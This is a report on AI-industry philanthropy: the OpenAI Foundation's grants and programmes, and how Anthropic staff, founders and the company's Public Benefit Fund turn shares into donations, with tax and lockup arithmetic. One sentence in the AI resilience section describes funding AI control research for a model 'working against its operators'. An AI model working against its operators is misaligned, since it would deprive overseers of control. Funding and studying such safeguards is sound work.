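One grant, for example, went to OpenADMET, a nonprofit project that studies what the body does to small-molecule drugs. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. Many fail because they don't work, but Mahajan and Trefethen also blame the difficulty of predicting how a molecule will be absorbed and move around the body. AI models could make better predictions with more measurements to learn from. Drug companies have many of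 these measurements, but publishing them would help their competitors.

OpenADMET will make new measurements and publish them for free, so it needs a donor to cover the cost. The project will also hold blinded competitions, in which entrants predict results that the organisers have measured but not yet released. The competitions show which prediction methods work on new molecules.

Mahajan and Trefethen model this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on the archive to predict a protein's shape, and the system demonstrated its accuracy in a similar blinded contest. The archive had been growing for almost fifty years by then, so the precedent is better evidence that open data can lead to useful results than that it will do so soon.

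Another of the project's grants funds CTD Commons, which will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed or abandoned drugs, including companies' correspondence with the US drug regulator, and publish them so that later teams can avoid the same mistakes. A further grant funds the University of North Carolina to study hundreds of tumours and learn which targets appear on the surface of cancer cells and how strongly a patient's immune system reacts to them. Developers of personalised cancer vaccines now have to infer much of this from genetic sequences.

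The Foundation has publicly described the kinds of data it wants, for researchers who hope for later grants. The data should usually be "connected", meaning that they follow a biological process through several steps, or else "scarce" or "direct".

### Community groups, cities and jobs

Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, runs a programme that helps nonprofits and public services use AI. Its first award was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, a group of American health organisations. The coalition will first try to double the rate at which patients are cured of hepatitis C in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Makanju writes in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that a cure has existed for more than ten years, yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. AI tools would search medical records for patients who have dropped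 out of care, and staff would contact them.

The People-First AI Fund makes much smaller grants. OpenAI promised the first $50 million in July 2025, after an advisory commission it had set up recommended helping community groups. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, nearly 3,000 groups answered an open call and 208 received money. The average grant was about $195,000. The Foundation's board recommended recipients for the remaining $9.5 million, and most of these recipients work in health. One of them, Every Cure, uses AI to search for new treatments among some 3,000 approved drugs.

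The 2026 round gave $50 million to 163 groups, an average of about $307,000, for community services, the arts and local journalism. JustFix, for example, is exploring AI tools that help New York tenants understand rent records and deal with eviction, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. The groups may spend the money as they like and use any company's AI products or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). That makes the fund less useful as marketing for ChatGPT.

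In October 2026 the Foundation joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million partnership to help cities around the world improve public services with AI. The two foundations choose projects through an open call. The $50 million is the partnership's total, so the OpenAI Foundation's own contribution may be smaller.

The Foundation announced a programme on jobs and the economy in late May 2026, after talks with unions, small businesses and economists. Its place among the Foundation's programmes has been less settled than that of the others. In June it was separate from AI resilience, but by October the Foundation no longer listed it among its three priority programmes, and job advertisements have placed "the future of the economy" under AI resilience.

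### What AI resilience includes

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads this programme. OpenAI's early staff believed that a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Zaremba still considers that critical, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle", according to Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing laboratories. The programme accordingly has four areas:

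- **Biological threats.** The Foundation favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. It also wants to detect outbreaks earlier and make dangerous materials harder to obtain.
- **Cybersecurity.** Large companies can pay for their own defences, so the money is meant mainly for important institutions that cannot.
- **AI model safety.** This covers whether AI systems are truthful, reliable and under human control.
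- **Young people.** The programme will pay for independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships.

The first two areas deal mostly with harm that people could do with AI, although the biological work also covers natural outbreaks. Only model safety is about the behaviour of the systems themselves. None of the four areas covers legislation, agreements between countries, or the power that AI could give to the companies and governments that control it, though other donors often count work on these topics as AI safety. Zaremba plans to add more areas later.

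In model safety, the Foundation wants to fund independent testing of AI models, industry standards and basic research, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. The research includes interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its operators. Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies already spend heavily on model safety but argues that independent institutions are also needed. The programme's staff are supposed to look for gaps, find people to start new organisations where necessary, and recommend grants to the Foundation's board. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company.

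Some of the support will not be cash. Lennart Heim leads a team that obtains computing power and access to AI models for grantees. The team is studying whether this helps them more than money would, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*. It plans to use several suppliers, but one of its new employees will manage the relationship with OpenAI. Some safety researchers may therefore come to rely on OpenAI for access to models as well as on the Foundation for money.

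### Grants from the company

OpenAI the company also gives money away, and news reports often attribute both its grants and the Foundation's to "OpenAI". Company grants do not count towards the Foundation's $25 billion or $1 billion. The company pays for them from its own budget, its managers can stop them at any time, and it does not have to list them on a public tax return as a charity does.

In August 2026 the company awarded grants to 14 policy projects run by independent organisations, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. The grants pay for work that tests, challenges or extends the proposals on AI and the economy that the company published in April. The company also runs a fellowship for outside safety researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, technical help and access to OpenAI's models, according to Waters's *OpenAI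 Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). In October the company pledged $5 million to pay mathematicians to check AI-produced results, as part of a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

The company and the nonprofit were harder to tell apart before the restructuring. The nonprofit's largest set of grants in 2024 was for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company had a research team of the same name, which it disbanded in May 2024.

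### The share for research on model safety

The nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024, including about $6.3 million, or 82%, for AI safety. Of the safety money, $4.9 million was for superalignment grants, which went mostly to universities, including $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley. Another $1 million went to the AI Safety Fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. These amounts come from Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a database for grant seekers. Kindora dates the grants to 2025, but they add up to the total on the return for 2024.

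The proportion fell sharply in 2025, when the People-First AI Fund accounted for $40.5 million of the year's roughly $41 million, leaving at most about $1 million for everything else.

The Foundation's announced funding for its own programmes in 2026 totals about $515 million. The calculation below excludes the Rockefeller partnership and assumes that the Foundation approved the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June.

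| Purpose | Announced in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health: Alzheimer's, public datasets, hepatitis C | $325m | 63% |
| AI resilience, all four areas | $130m | 25% |
| People-First AI Fund | $59.5m | 12% |

Zaremba did not say how the $130 million would be divided among the four areas. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, or 6% of the total. That is a little less than Coefficient Giving awarded to Redwood Research alone in November 2025. Even if model safety received all $130 million, its share would be 25% of the total, far below its share in 2024. The amount has probably risen, though, because 5% of the $130 million would exceed the 2024 figure of $6.3 million.

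In June Zaremba promised to name the recipients soon. On 23 November, the OpenAI Foundation's ten newest headlines went back to June, and none announced these grants. Some recipients may have announced theirs separately.

The $515 million is only about half of what the Foundation has approved. The other half presumably includes its work on jobs and on AI forecasts for small farmers, and it may include more money for AI resilience. Manifund's list of funders includes a forecast that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Even if all four areas of AI resilience count as AI safety, that is about $120 million more than Zaremba described in June.

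The Foundation may also struggle to spend much on model safety until it hires someone to choose the grants. Taylor named it a priority in March 2026, but eight months later the Foundation was still advertising for the programme's first grantmaker.

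## How AI company employees turn shares into donations

At Anthropic, thousands of employees each decide how much of their own shares to give away, while one board decides what the OpenAI Foundation funds. Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the company's donation programme. They pledge shares to charity, and Anthropic adds up to three of its own for each share they give. At $95 a share, roughly the price early on the first day of trading in November 2026, the pledges and match were worth about $76 billion. Most of that money cannot reach a charity before spring 2027.

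### From pay to grant

An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2023 might receive part of her pay in shares. These vest, or become hers, gradually while she works there. At most technology companies, this takes about four years. If she leaves early, she loses any unvested shares. New employees traditionally wait a year for their first shares to vest. OpenAI cut that wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Some employees instead receive options to buy shares at a fixed price, and they have to buy the shares before they can donate them.

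The engineer then pledges some of her shares under Anthropic's donation programme. Anthropic filed a donation-matching document with its stock market registration in October 2026. It is one of the 33 exhibits that Rijo described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

A pledge is a promise of a future gift. The gift becomes irrevocable when a charity takes ownership of the shares, and only then can the donor claim a tax deduction. US courts enforce some promises to charities before that point, typically when the charity has relied on the promise or given something in return, though state laws differ. Anthropic's promise of a match might count as something in return, so a pledge under the programme could bind an employee sooner than a casual promise would. In early 2026 employees apparently still owned almost all the shares they had pledged, so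 how much of that money is certain depends partly on whether their pledges are binding.

The engineer completes the gift by transferring the shares to a charity, often one that runs donor-advised funds. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Anthropic works with several providers of these funds, including Daffy. After the transfer, the engineer can only recommend when to sell the shares and who should receive the proceeds.

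Anthropic matches her gift with shares of its Class N stock. These have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that trade on the Nasdaq exchange but generally no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). When a charity sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally turns into an ordinary Class A share, so the missing vote should not lower the price. (OpenAI also has shares called Class N, but those carry the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors.)

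Even with large stakes and voting rights, the charities would have little influence over Anthropic, because its co-founders own a company that holds 50.1% of the voting power on most matters. Rijo reported that two charitable shareholders have also given Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an irrevocable right to vote their shares.

The fund can sell the shares without paying tax. The engineer then recommends a grant, and the host charity checks that the recipient is eligible and sends the money. She may recommend the grant within a week or leave the money invested for twenty years. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that he expects this generation of donors to give faster than earlier ones. He has a business interest in saying so, but people who expect AI to change the world within a few years do have a reason to hurry.

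### Two sets of terms

Anthropic used to advertise to job applicants that it would match donated shares three to one, on up to half of an employee's shares. Around the beginning of 2025, it reduced the match for new hires to one to one, on up to a quarter of their shares. People who joined in 2024 or earlier kept the old terms. The co-founders, who have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, do not receive the match.

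The table compares two employees who each have $10 million of shares and pledge as much as Anthropic will match.

| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she pledges | $5m | $2.5m |
| Shares Anthropic adds | $15m | $2.5m |
| Total for charity | $20m | $5m |
| Shares she keeps | $5m | $7.5m |

With the match, the engineer from 2023 can therefore send charities twice the value of all her shares and still keep half of them. Her colleague who joined later can send a quarter as much from a holding of the same size. Both can give more, but without a match on the additional donations.

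If the matching shares also go into the engineer's donor-advised fund, as seems likely, she can recommend grants for the whole $20 million. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation with its own staff, is expected to give the same amount to AI safety in 2026, according to Manifund's list of funders. The engineer would have to choose the grants in her spare time or pay somebody to advise her.

Anthropic matches donated shares with more shares, so the dollar value of both the gift and the match changes with the share price. If the engineer's gift and match are worth $20 million at $95 a share, they are worth about $18.5 million at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November 2026. The matching ratio does not protect charities from a fall in the price, because the match loses value at the same rate as the gift.

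### The tax advantage of giving shares

An employee who wants to support a charity usually does better by donating shares than by selling them and donating the cash, because neither she nor the charity pays tax on the donated shares' increase in value.

In the earlier example, the engineer's shares cost $10,000 and are now worth $1 million. If she sells them, she owes federal tax of up to 23.8% on the $990,000 gain, made up of a 20% capital gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income. At the full rate, she keeps about $764,000. The table compares donating all of that money with donating the shares themselves, assuming she can use the whole deduction and each dollar deducted saves her 35 cents in tax.

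| | Sells first and gives the cash | Gives the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax on the gain | $236,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $764,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Income tax she saves through the deduction | $268,000 | $350,000 |
| What the gift costs her | $497,000 | $414,000 |

The last row shows how much less money she has than if she had sold the shares and kept the proceeds. If she gives the shares instead of selling them and donating the after-tax proceeds, the charity gets $236,000 more and she is $83,000 better off. The advantage is larger in California, which taxes capital gains at up to 13.3%.

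The match makes a much bigger difference, because it applies to donated shares but not to cash. On the old terms, a gift of $1 million in shares brings charities $4 million and costs the engineer about $414,000, or about 10 cents for each dollar the charities receive. On the new terms, the gift costs the engineer about 21 cents for each dollar they receive.

A new tax law made these gifts slightly less attractive from January 2026. Donors can now deduct only the part of their yearly gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their income. For people in the top tax bracket, a deducted dollar saves at most 35 cents, down from 37. An employee with an income of $3 million loses the deduction on her first $15,000 of gifts, which costs her about $5,000. Neither change is likely to discourage someone with a 3-to-1 match.

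The older limit of 30% of income a year matters more to employees who give away a large part of their wealth. Suppose the engineer gives $5 million of shares to her fund and sells her other $5 million in the same year. With her salary, her income that year is $5.5 million, so she can deduct at most $1.65 million. She can carry the rest forward for five years. If her income is $1 million in each of those years, she can deduct another $300,000 a year. Over the six years she deducts $3.15 million, and the remaining $1.85 million of the deduction expires.

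She could save more tax by giving the shares in several parts, since each gift has its own six-year deduction period. The tax rules therefore give the most generous employees a reason to spread out their gifts, even if the groups they support need the money sooner.

Recent hires also gain less from donating shares. To deduct the full market value, a donor must have owned the shares for more than a year. Many technology companies pay staff in restricted stock units, which turn into shares on a set date. The employee pays income tax on the shares' value that day, and that value counts as her cost when capital gains are calculated. If she received shares at $95 and the price is now $87.64, she has no gain, so donating them saves her no capital gains tax. She might do better to sell the shares, claim the loss and donate the cash, but she would lose the match.

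Other taxpayers cover much of the cost of these gifts. When the engineer gives $1 million of shares, the federal government forgoes up to $586,000 through the deduction and the untaxed gain, assuming she would otherwise have sold the shares. Had she kept them until she died, her heirs could have sold them without paying tax on the gain up to that point. Either way, a public subsidy this large is an argument for letting the public see where the money goes, which donor-advised funds make difficult.

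### How much employees have pledged

The news site TechCrunch estimated on 19 November 2026 that employees had pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and that the matching shares would be worth about $53 billion. Canelakes reported both figures, which assume a price of $95 a share. At that price, the pledges come to about 242 million shares and the match to about 558 million. The table gives the value of these shares at three prices.

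| Price per share | Employees' pledges | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83, the price in the stock market listing | $20bn | $46bn | $66bn |
| $87.64, close on 23 November 2026 | $21bn | $49bn | $70bn |
| $95, early trading on 19 November 2026 | $23bn | $53bn | $76bn |

The match averages 2.3 shares for each share pledged, so most of the pledged value must be on the old 3-to-1 terms rather than the new 1-to-1 terms. If *x* is the fraction on the old terms, then 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 2.3, so *x* is about 0.65. About $15 billion of pledges on the old terms would bring $45 billion in matching shares, and about $8 billion on the new terms would bring another $8 billion. If employees have also pledged unmatched shares beyond Anthropic's limits, an even larger part of the matched pledges is on the old terms.

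People who joined by 2024 therefore account for about two-thirds of the pledges, and for $60 billion of the $76 billion total including the match. Anthropic was much smaller then, so a fairly small number of early employees will direct most of this money. They received their shares when the company was worth far less, and they could pledge twice as large a fraction of them as later employees could.

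Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to Pollard. If half of them made all the pledges, the average pledge would be nearly $9 million. Former employees may have made some of the pledges, which would lower the average. The total may also include unvested shares, and some of those will never reach a charity because employees will leave before the shares vest.

The limits on the match also indicate how much the donors are keeping. If nobody pledged more than Anthropic would match, donors on the old terms own at least $30 billion of shares and those on the new terms at least $32 billion. Together they would still have at least $39 billion after giving away $23 billion. So unless they sell their remaining shares, even very generous employees will usually have a large stake in Anthropic while they decide which research to fund.

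### Tender offers and the lockup

Before Anthropic's shares traded publicly, employees generally needed the company's permission to sell. In February 2026, shortly after raising money at a valuation of $380 billion, Anthropic opened a tender offer that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer. They reportedly sold about $5 billion in total, with each person limited to $10 million before tax.

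Donor-advised funds reportedly sold only about $250 million of shares in the same offer. Employees wanted their funds to sell more, but the rules did not allow it. The $250 million was nearly half of the $566 million that Manifund's list recorded for all AI safety funders in 2025, although the employees could give the money to any charitable cause.

If the $250 million of stock had been held until the listing, it would probably have been worth more than three times as much, even allowing for new shares, because Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November. But selling early gave the funds cash they could grant in 2026, and they no longer had to worry about the share price. A research group that needed to hire in the summer could not have used shares that nobody was allowed to sell.

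If an employee gives shares to a charity when a sale of those shares is already practically certain, the tax authorities can treat her as the seller and tax her on the gain. Completing the gift well before a tender offer closes reduces this risk.

An employee who sells shares and keeps the proceeds pays tax, but she can use the money for things that a donor-advised fund is not allowed to support, such as election campaigns. According to Transformer, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four candidates' campaigns by March 2026, a tiny amount compared with the tender offer.

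Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Canelakes explained that most holders cannot sell during a lockup of up to 180 days. The lockup runs from the date of the final prospectus, 18 November, so it ends by mid-May 2027. It could end somewhat earlier, after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results.

Anthropic's lockup prevents many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard. In some other listings, insiders may give shares away during the lockup if the recipient agrees not to sell them until it ends. Anthropic's terms are stricter, so many employees cannot complete their gifts in 2026 even if they have already chosen a charity.

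This can also raise their taxes. Donors cannot carry an unused deduction back to an earlier year. An employee who earned $8 million in 2026, for example from the tender offer, cannot reduce her tax on that income by giving shares in May 2027. If she also sells many shares in 2027, she can use the deduction against the income from those sales.

After the lockup, the funds will have a lot of stock to sell. The pledges and the match come to about 800 million shares, compared with the 980 million that investors bought in the record listing. Other employees and early investors will want to sell at the same time. The funds will probably sell over months or years to avoid pushing the price down, and donors who expect Anthropic to keep growing may not want to sell at all. In March, buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell.

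### What the match costs other shareholders

Anthropic spends no cash on the match, but the new shares dilute the existing ones, as OpenAI's fundraising diluted the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares promised to staff and others. This implies roughly 18 billion shares. If that number excludes the 558 million shares for the match, issuing them would reduce everyone else's stake by about 3%, so an investor with $1 billion of stock would lose about $30 million. If it includes them, the valuation already accounts for the loss.

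The company also has to record the value of the shares it gives away as an expense. Anthropic recorded $540 million of charitable contributions in 2025. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* covers a non-cash expense of more than $660 million for October 2025 to March 2026, which the company later disclosed to prospective investors. The two periods overlap by three months, so adding the amounts would count some shares twice.

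These expenses are small beside a match of $53 billion, partly because the shares were worth less then. But $660 million was only about 0.17% of the company at February's valuation of $380 billion, while the whole match is about 3%, so Anthropic has probably recorded only a small part of the cost. If it records the rest as employees complete their gifts, and the share price stays near its November level, the programme could produce an expense of tens of billions of dollars in 2027 and later. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so an expense of that size could turn a profit into a large reported loss without any cash leaving the company.

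The match is a form of pay, and it benefits shareholders by attracting people who care more about how their money is used than about having more of it. Some of them might otherwise have worked at a nonprofit or outside the AI industry. But on the old terms the match is expensive. An early employee with $10 million of shares who pledges half of them costs the other shareholders $25 million in stock, counting $10 million in her own shares and $15 million in the match. For a later hire, the total is $12.5 million.

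This arithmetic is probably why Anthropic changed the terms. The match could reach 150% of an employee's own shares under the old offer, but can reach only 25% for later hires. If Anthropic had kept the old terms while hiring thousands of people, the match could have become one of its largest costs.

Some investors may still object that they would rather choose their own charities. Those who bought in the listing could read about the programme beforehand, and Anthropic had advertised it to job applicants since at least 2022, so few can have been surprised. Investors also have little power to stop it, because the co-founders' company holds a majority of the votes on most questions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it can defend the programme as part of its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

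### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its employees can donate them only when the company allows it. In November 2025 OpenAI told current and former staff that they could once again donate some of their shares, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). About 18 months earlier, staff had first heard to expect a donation round after a planned share sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank.

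That sale took place around the end of 2024. About 400 current and former employees could sell shares at $210 each, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion (Goldman, 2024). The opportunity to donate came almost a year later, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Anyone who had waited could give much more, but charities had gone without the money in the meantime.

Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reported that once the donation round opened, employees had only a short time to decide how much to give and to whom. OpenAI advised them to consult a tax or financial adviser, which is hard to do in a hurry. Some early employees had received six-figure share grants in 2019 that were now worth millions. A donor-advised fund helps because an employee can give the shares before the deadline and choose the final recipients later.

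OpenAI has no publicly known program that matches employees' donations with company shares, so its employees have the ordinary tax reasons to donate but not the much stronger incentive that Anthropic offers. OpenAI expects to go public in the first half of 2027. After that and any lockup, employees should be able to donate shares whenever they like.

Google DeepMind's employees have been able to donate their company shares for years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays them partly in its shares, which have traded publicly since 2004. Once the shares vest, employees can give them to any charity that accepts stock, except when the company's rules temporarily bar them from trading. Google also matches its employees' charitable gifts, up to about $10,000 a person each year in the United States.

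| Employer | Company match | When staff can donate shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, joined in 2024 or earlier | 3-to-1 on up to half of their shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic, joined later | 1-to-1 on up to a quarter of their shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| OpenAI | None publicly known | When the company opens a donation round |
| Google DeepMind | About $10,000 a year | Almost any time after vesting |

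If one employee at each company gave $5 million of shares in a year, charities would receive about $5 million from the OpenAI employee, $5.01 million from the Google DeepMind employee and $20 million from an early Anthropic employee with at least $10 million of shares. Differences in company culture widen the gap. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined.

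Research groups that accept employees' donations are therefore likely to depend far more on Anthropic's staff than on its competitors' staff. Even a group that receives money from employees of all three companies could get most of it from Anthropic's.

Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where the tax rules are different. British taxpayers who give listed shares to a UK charity can deduct the shares' value from their taxable income, and they owe no capital gains tax on the gift. For unlisted shares, they generally get only the capital gains tax relief. Anthropic's London staff therefore had less reason than their American colleagues to give shares before November 2026, and they gain more from the listing.

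## Anthropic's founders' pledges and its Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 in November 2026. Each founder can withdraw the pledge at any time. Anthropic has also placed 5% of its own shares, worth about $70 billion at that price, in a company it owns called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic still owns these shares through the Fund, and its board decides what to do with them.

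### The founders' 80%

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, started Anthropic with Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic dates their pledge to the company's founding, but it became widely known in January 2026, when Dario Amodei wrote about it in an essay on the risks of AI. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that rich people have an obligation to help prevent it. At the time, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion. By November, each founder's pledge alone was worth about $16 billion.

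Anthropic's seven founders each have between 231 million and 244 million shares, or 1.4% to 1.5% of the company, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Together they have about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Those pledged shares were worth $79 billion at the last private price of about $59 a share, and $118 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November.

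All these values use the number of shares the founders held before the listing. Anthropic named all seven as sellers in its draft prospectus, so they may own somewhat fewer now. Dario and Daniela Amodei had also sold some shares in April at $25.91 each, according to 张's article *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权* on a Chinese financial news site. It is unclear whether the founders will count shares they have already sold towards the 80%.

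Canelakes reported that Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that have no legal force. No charity could sue a founder who did not give. The founders also do not receive the match that might make an employee's pledge binding. If a founder died before giving, the shares would pass under the founder's will.

The founders have not settled when they will give, how much each will give at a time, or who will receive it. They could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The choice of vehicle affects how soon the money must be paid out and how much of it the public can trace.

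A single private foundation for all seven founders would run into the limit on business holdings, because its insiders would control more than half of Anthropic's votes. Seven separate foundations could probably avoid the limit. The law ignores stakes of up to 2% of a company, and 80% of one founder's holding is about 1.2% of Anthropic.

One of the first gifts may go to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to the programme, according to Pollard.

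### The lockup and the founders' votes

The founders must wait longer than their employees to sell or transfer most of their shares. Their lockup lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, but can end earlier, after Anthropic publishes its third-quarter 2027 results. They can sell or give away part of their holdings after about 180 days, in mid-May 2027. Most of the $112 billion therefore cannot reach a charity before the autumn of 2027.

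Founders of other companies often keep their shares to retain control, but Anthropic's founders have less reason to. Their 50.1% of the votes belongs to the Founder LLC, which they own together, and does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep. A founder remains a member by keeping at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing, as Sataua explained, and each member has one vote. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares without losing any influence over how the LLC votes.

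### What became of earlier pledges

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills, but that promise has no legal force either.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, checked in 2025 whether signers of the Giving Pledge had kept it. Of the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had nearly quadrupled. The group found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living couple among those first signers who had given away half of their wealth. Of 22 signers who had died, eight had kept the promise. The record of the living signers is weaker evidence than that of the dead, because the pledge allows signers to wait until they die, so the living still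 have time to fulfill it.

Even a generous donor can keep getting richer if his shares rise quickly. Suppose a founder starts with $20 billion in shares that rise by 15% a year, and gives away 5% of them at the end of each year. After ten years he will have given away almost $18 billion and will still have about $48 billion. To reduce his fortune, he would have to give away more than 13% of it each year.

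Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects people with AI fortunes to give more urgently, because they see great danger and great promise in the technology. A founder who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has little reason to put off giving until old age. Unlike most signers of the Giving Pledge, the Anthropic founders have also named a percentage well above half.

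People can change their minds about giving. Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge, and the investor Peter Thiel reportedly encouraged him to abandon it, arguing that Bill Gates would give the money "to left-wing nonprofits".

Donors who want to make sure they don't change their minds can give their shares away early. Moskovitz and Tuna did something like this in 2025, when they transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit they have not named so that they would not profit from it. Anthropic's founders had a tax reason to wait if they planned to use private foundations, because while the shares were unlisted they could have deducted only what those shares had cost them. The listing removed that reason, so what they transfer after the lockup ends will be much better evidence of their intentions than the pledge.

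### What kind of body the Public Benefit Fund is

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026 and contributed 846,840,960 shares to it. That was 5% of the company on 30 June, counting all the shares promised to staff and others. The listing created new shares, so the Fund's stake is now about 4.7%. The stake was worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November.

The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form over a 501(c)(3) charity to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving", including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. A charity can pay people too, but only if they belong to a group it has a charitable reason to help, such as people in poverty. The Fund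 could pay every worker in an affected industry, including well-paid ones, or invest in a business that retrains them.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may not spend much on safety research. Anthropic says that it keeps research on AI safety and interpretability inside the company because the work has commercial as well as public value. It created the Fund to pursue its mission in other ways, and the one problem it discusses in detail is the effect of AI on jobs. The Fund's LLC structure would not prevent it from paying independent safety researchers, but Anthropic has not promised that it will.

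Anthropic owns the Fund, so shares it puts there stay within its corporate group. The shares legally exist, but Anthropic does not count them as outstanding in its accounts while the Fund holds them. If the Fund sells any, the cash belongs to an Anthropic subsidiary until the Fund gives it away. If Anthropic failed, its creditors could probably reach that cash, but they could not normally reach money that a charity had already received.

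As with any LLC, money put into the Fund is not tax-deductible until the Fund gives it to a charity, and American companies can deduct such gifts only up to 10% of their taxable income. Payments directly to workers would not count as charitable gifts.

### Who decides how to spend it

Anthropic's board will decide what the Fund gives until the board approves a separate governance structure, according to the prospectus passages quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The board may also transfer, donate or sell the Fund's shares. (Token Runner is a website about AI that its makers build with Anthropic's model Claude.)

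The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of that board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other seats. This gives the Fund some distance from the founders' personal interests. But every director must also weigh the interests of Anthropic's shareholders, and a gift that helps the public may cost those shareholders money or help a critic of the company.

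Anthropic has promised not to use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The law sets no such limit on an LLC, so the restriction is voluntary. Anthropic made the promise in its October announcement, but Token Runner found that the company did not repeat it in the prospectus. The promise does not cover Anthropic's other money. The company's gifts to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, have reached $40 million in 2026.

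It is also unclear whether shareholders have approved the Fund. Anthropic announced it "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, Anthropic reported in its prospectus that it had contributed the shares, but did not mention a vote. Gamboa (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*, that shareholders still had to approve the Fund after the listing. If a simple majority is enough, the founders' LLC can decide such a vote alone.

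Anthropic has said it will publish more about the Fund's governance in the coming months. As of late November it had set no timetable for spending and had shared little about which causes or organisations the Fund would support. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that it was also unclear how much the public will be able to see and who will choose the beneficiaries. In the same article, Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said it was hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract". He advised Anthropic to support effective nonprofits that already exist, and to avoid the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that success in business had taught them how to give.

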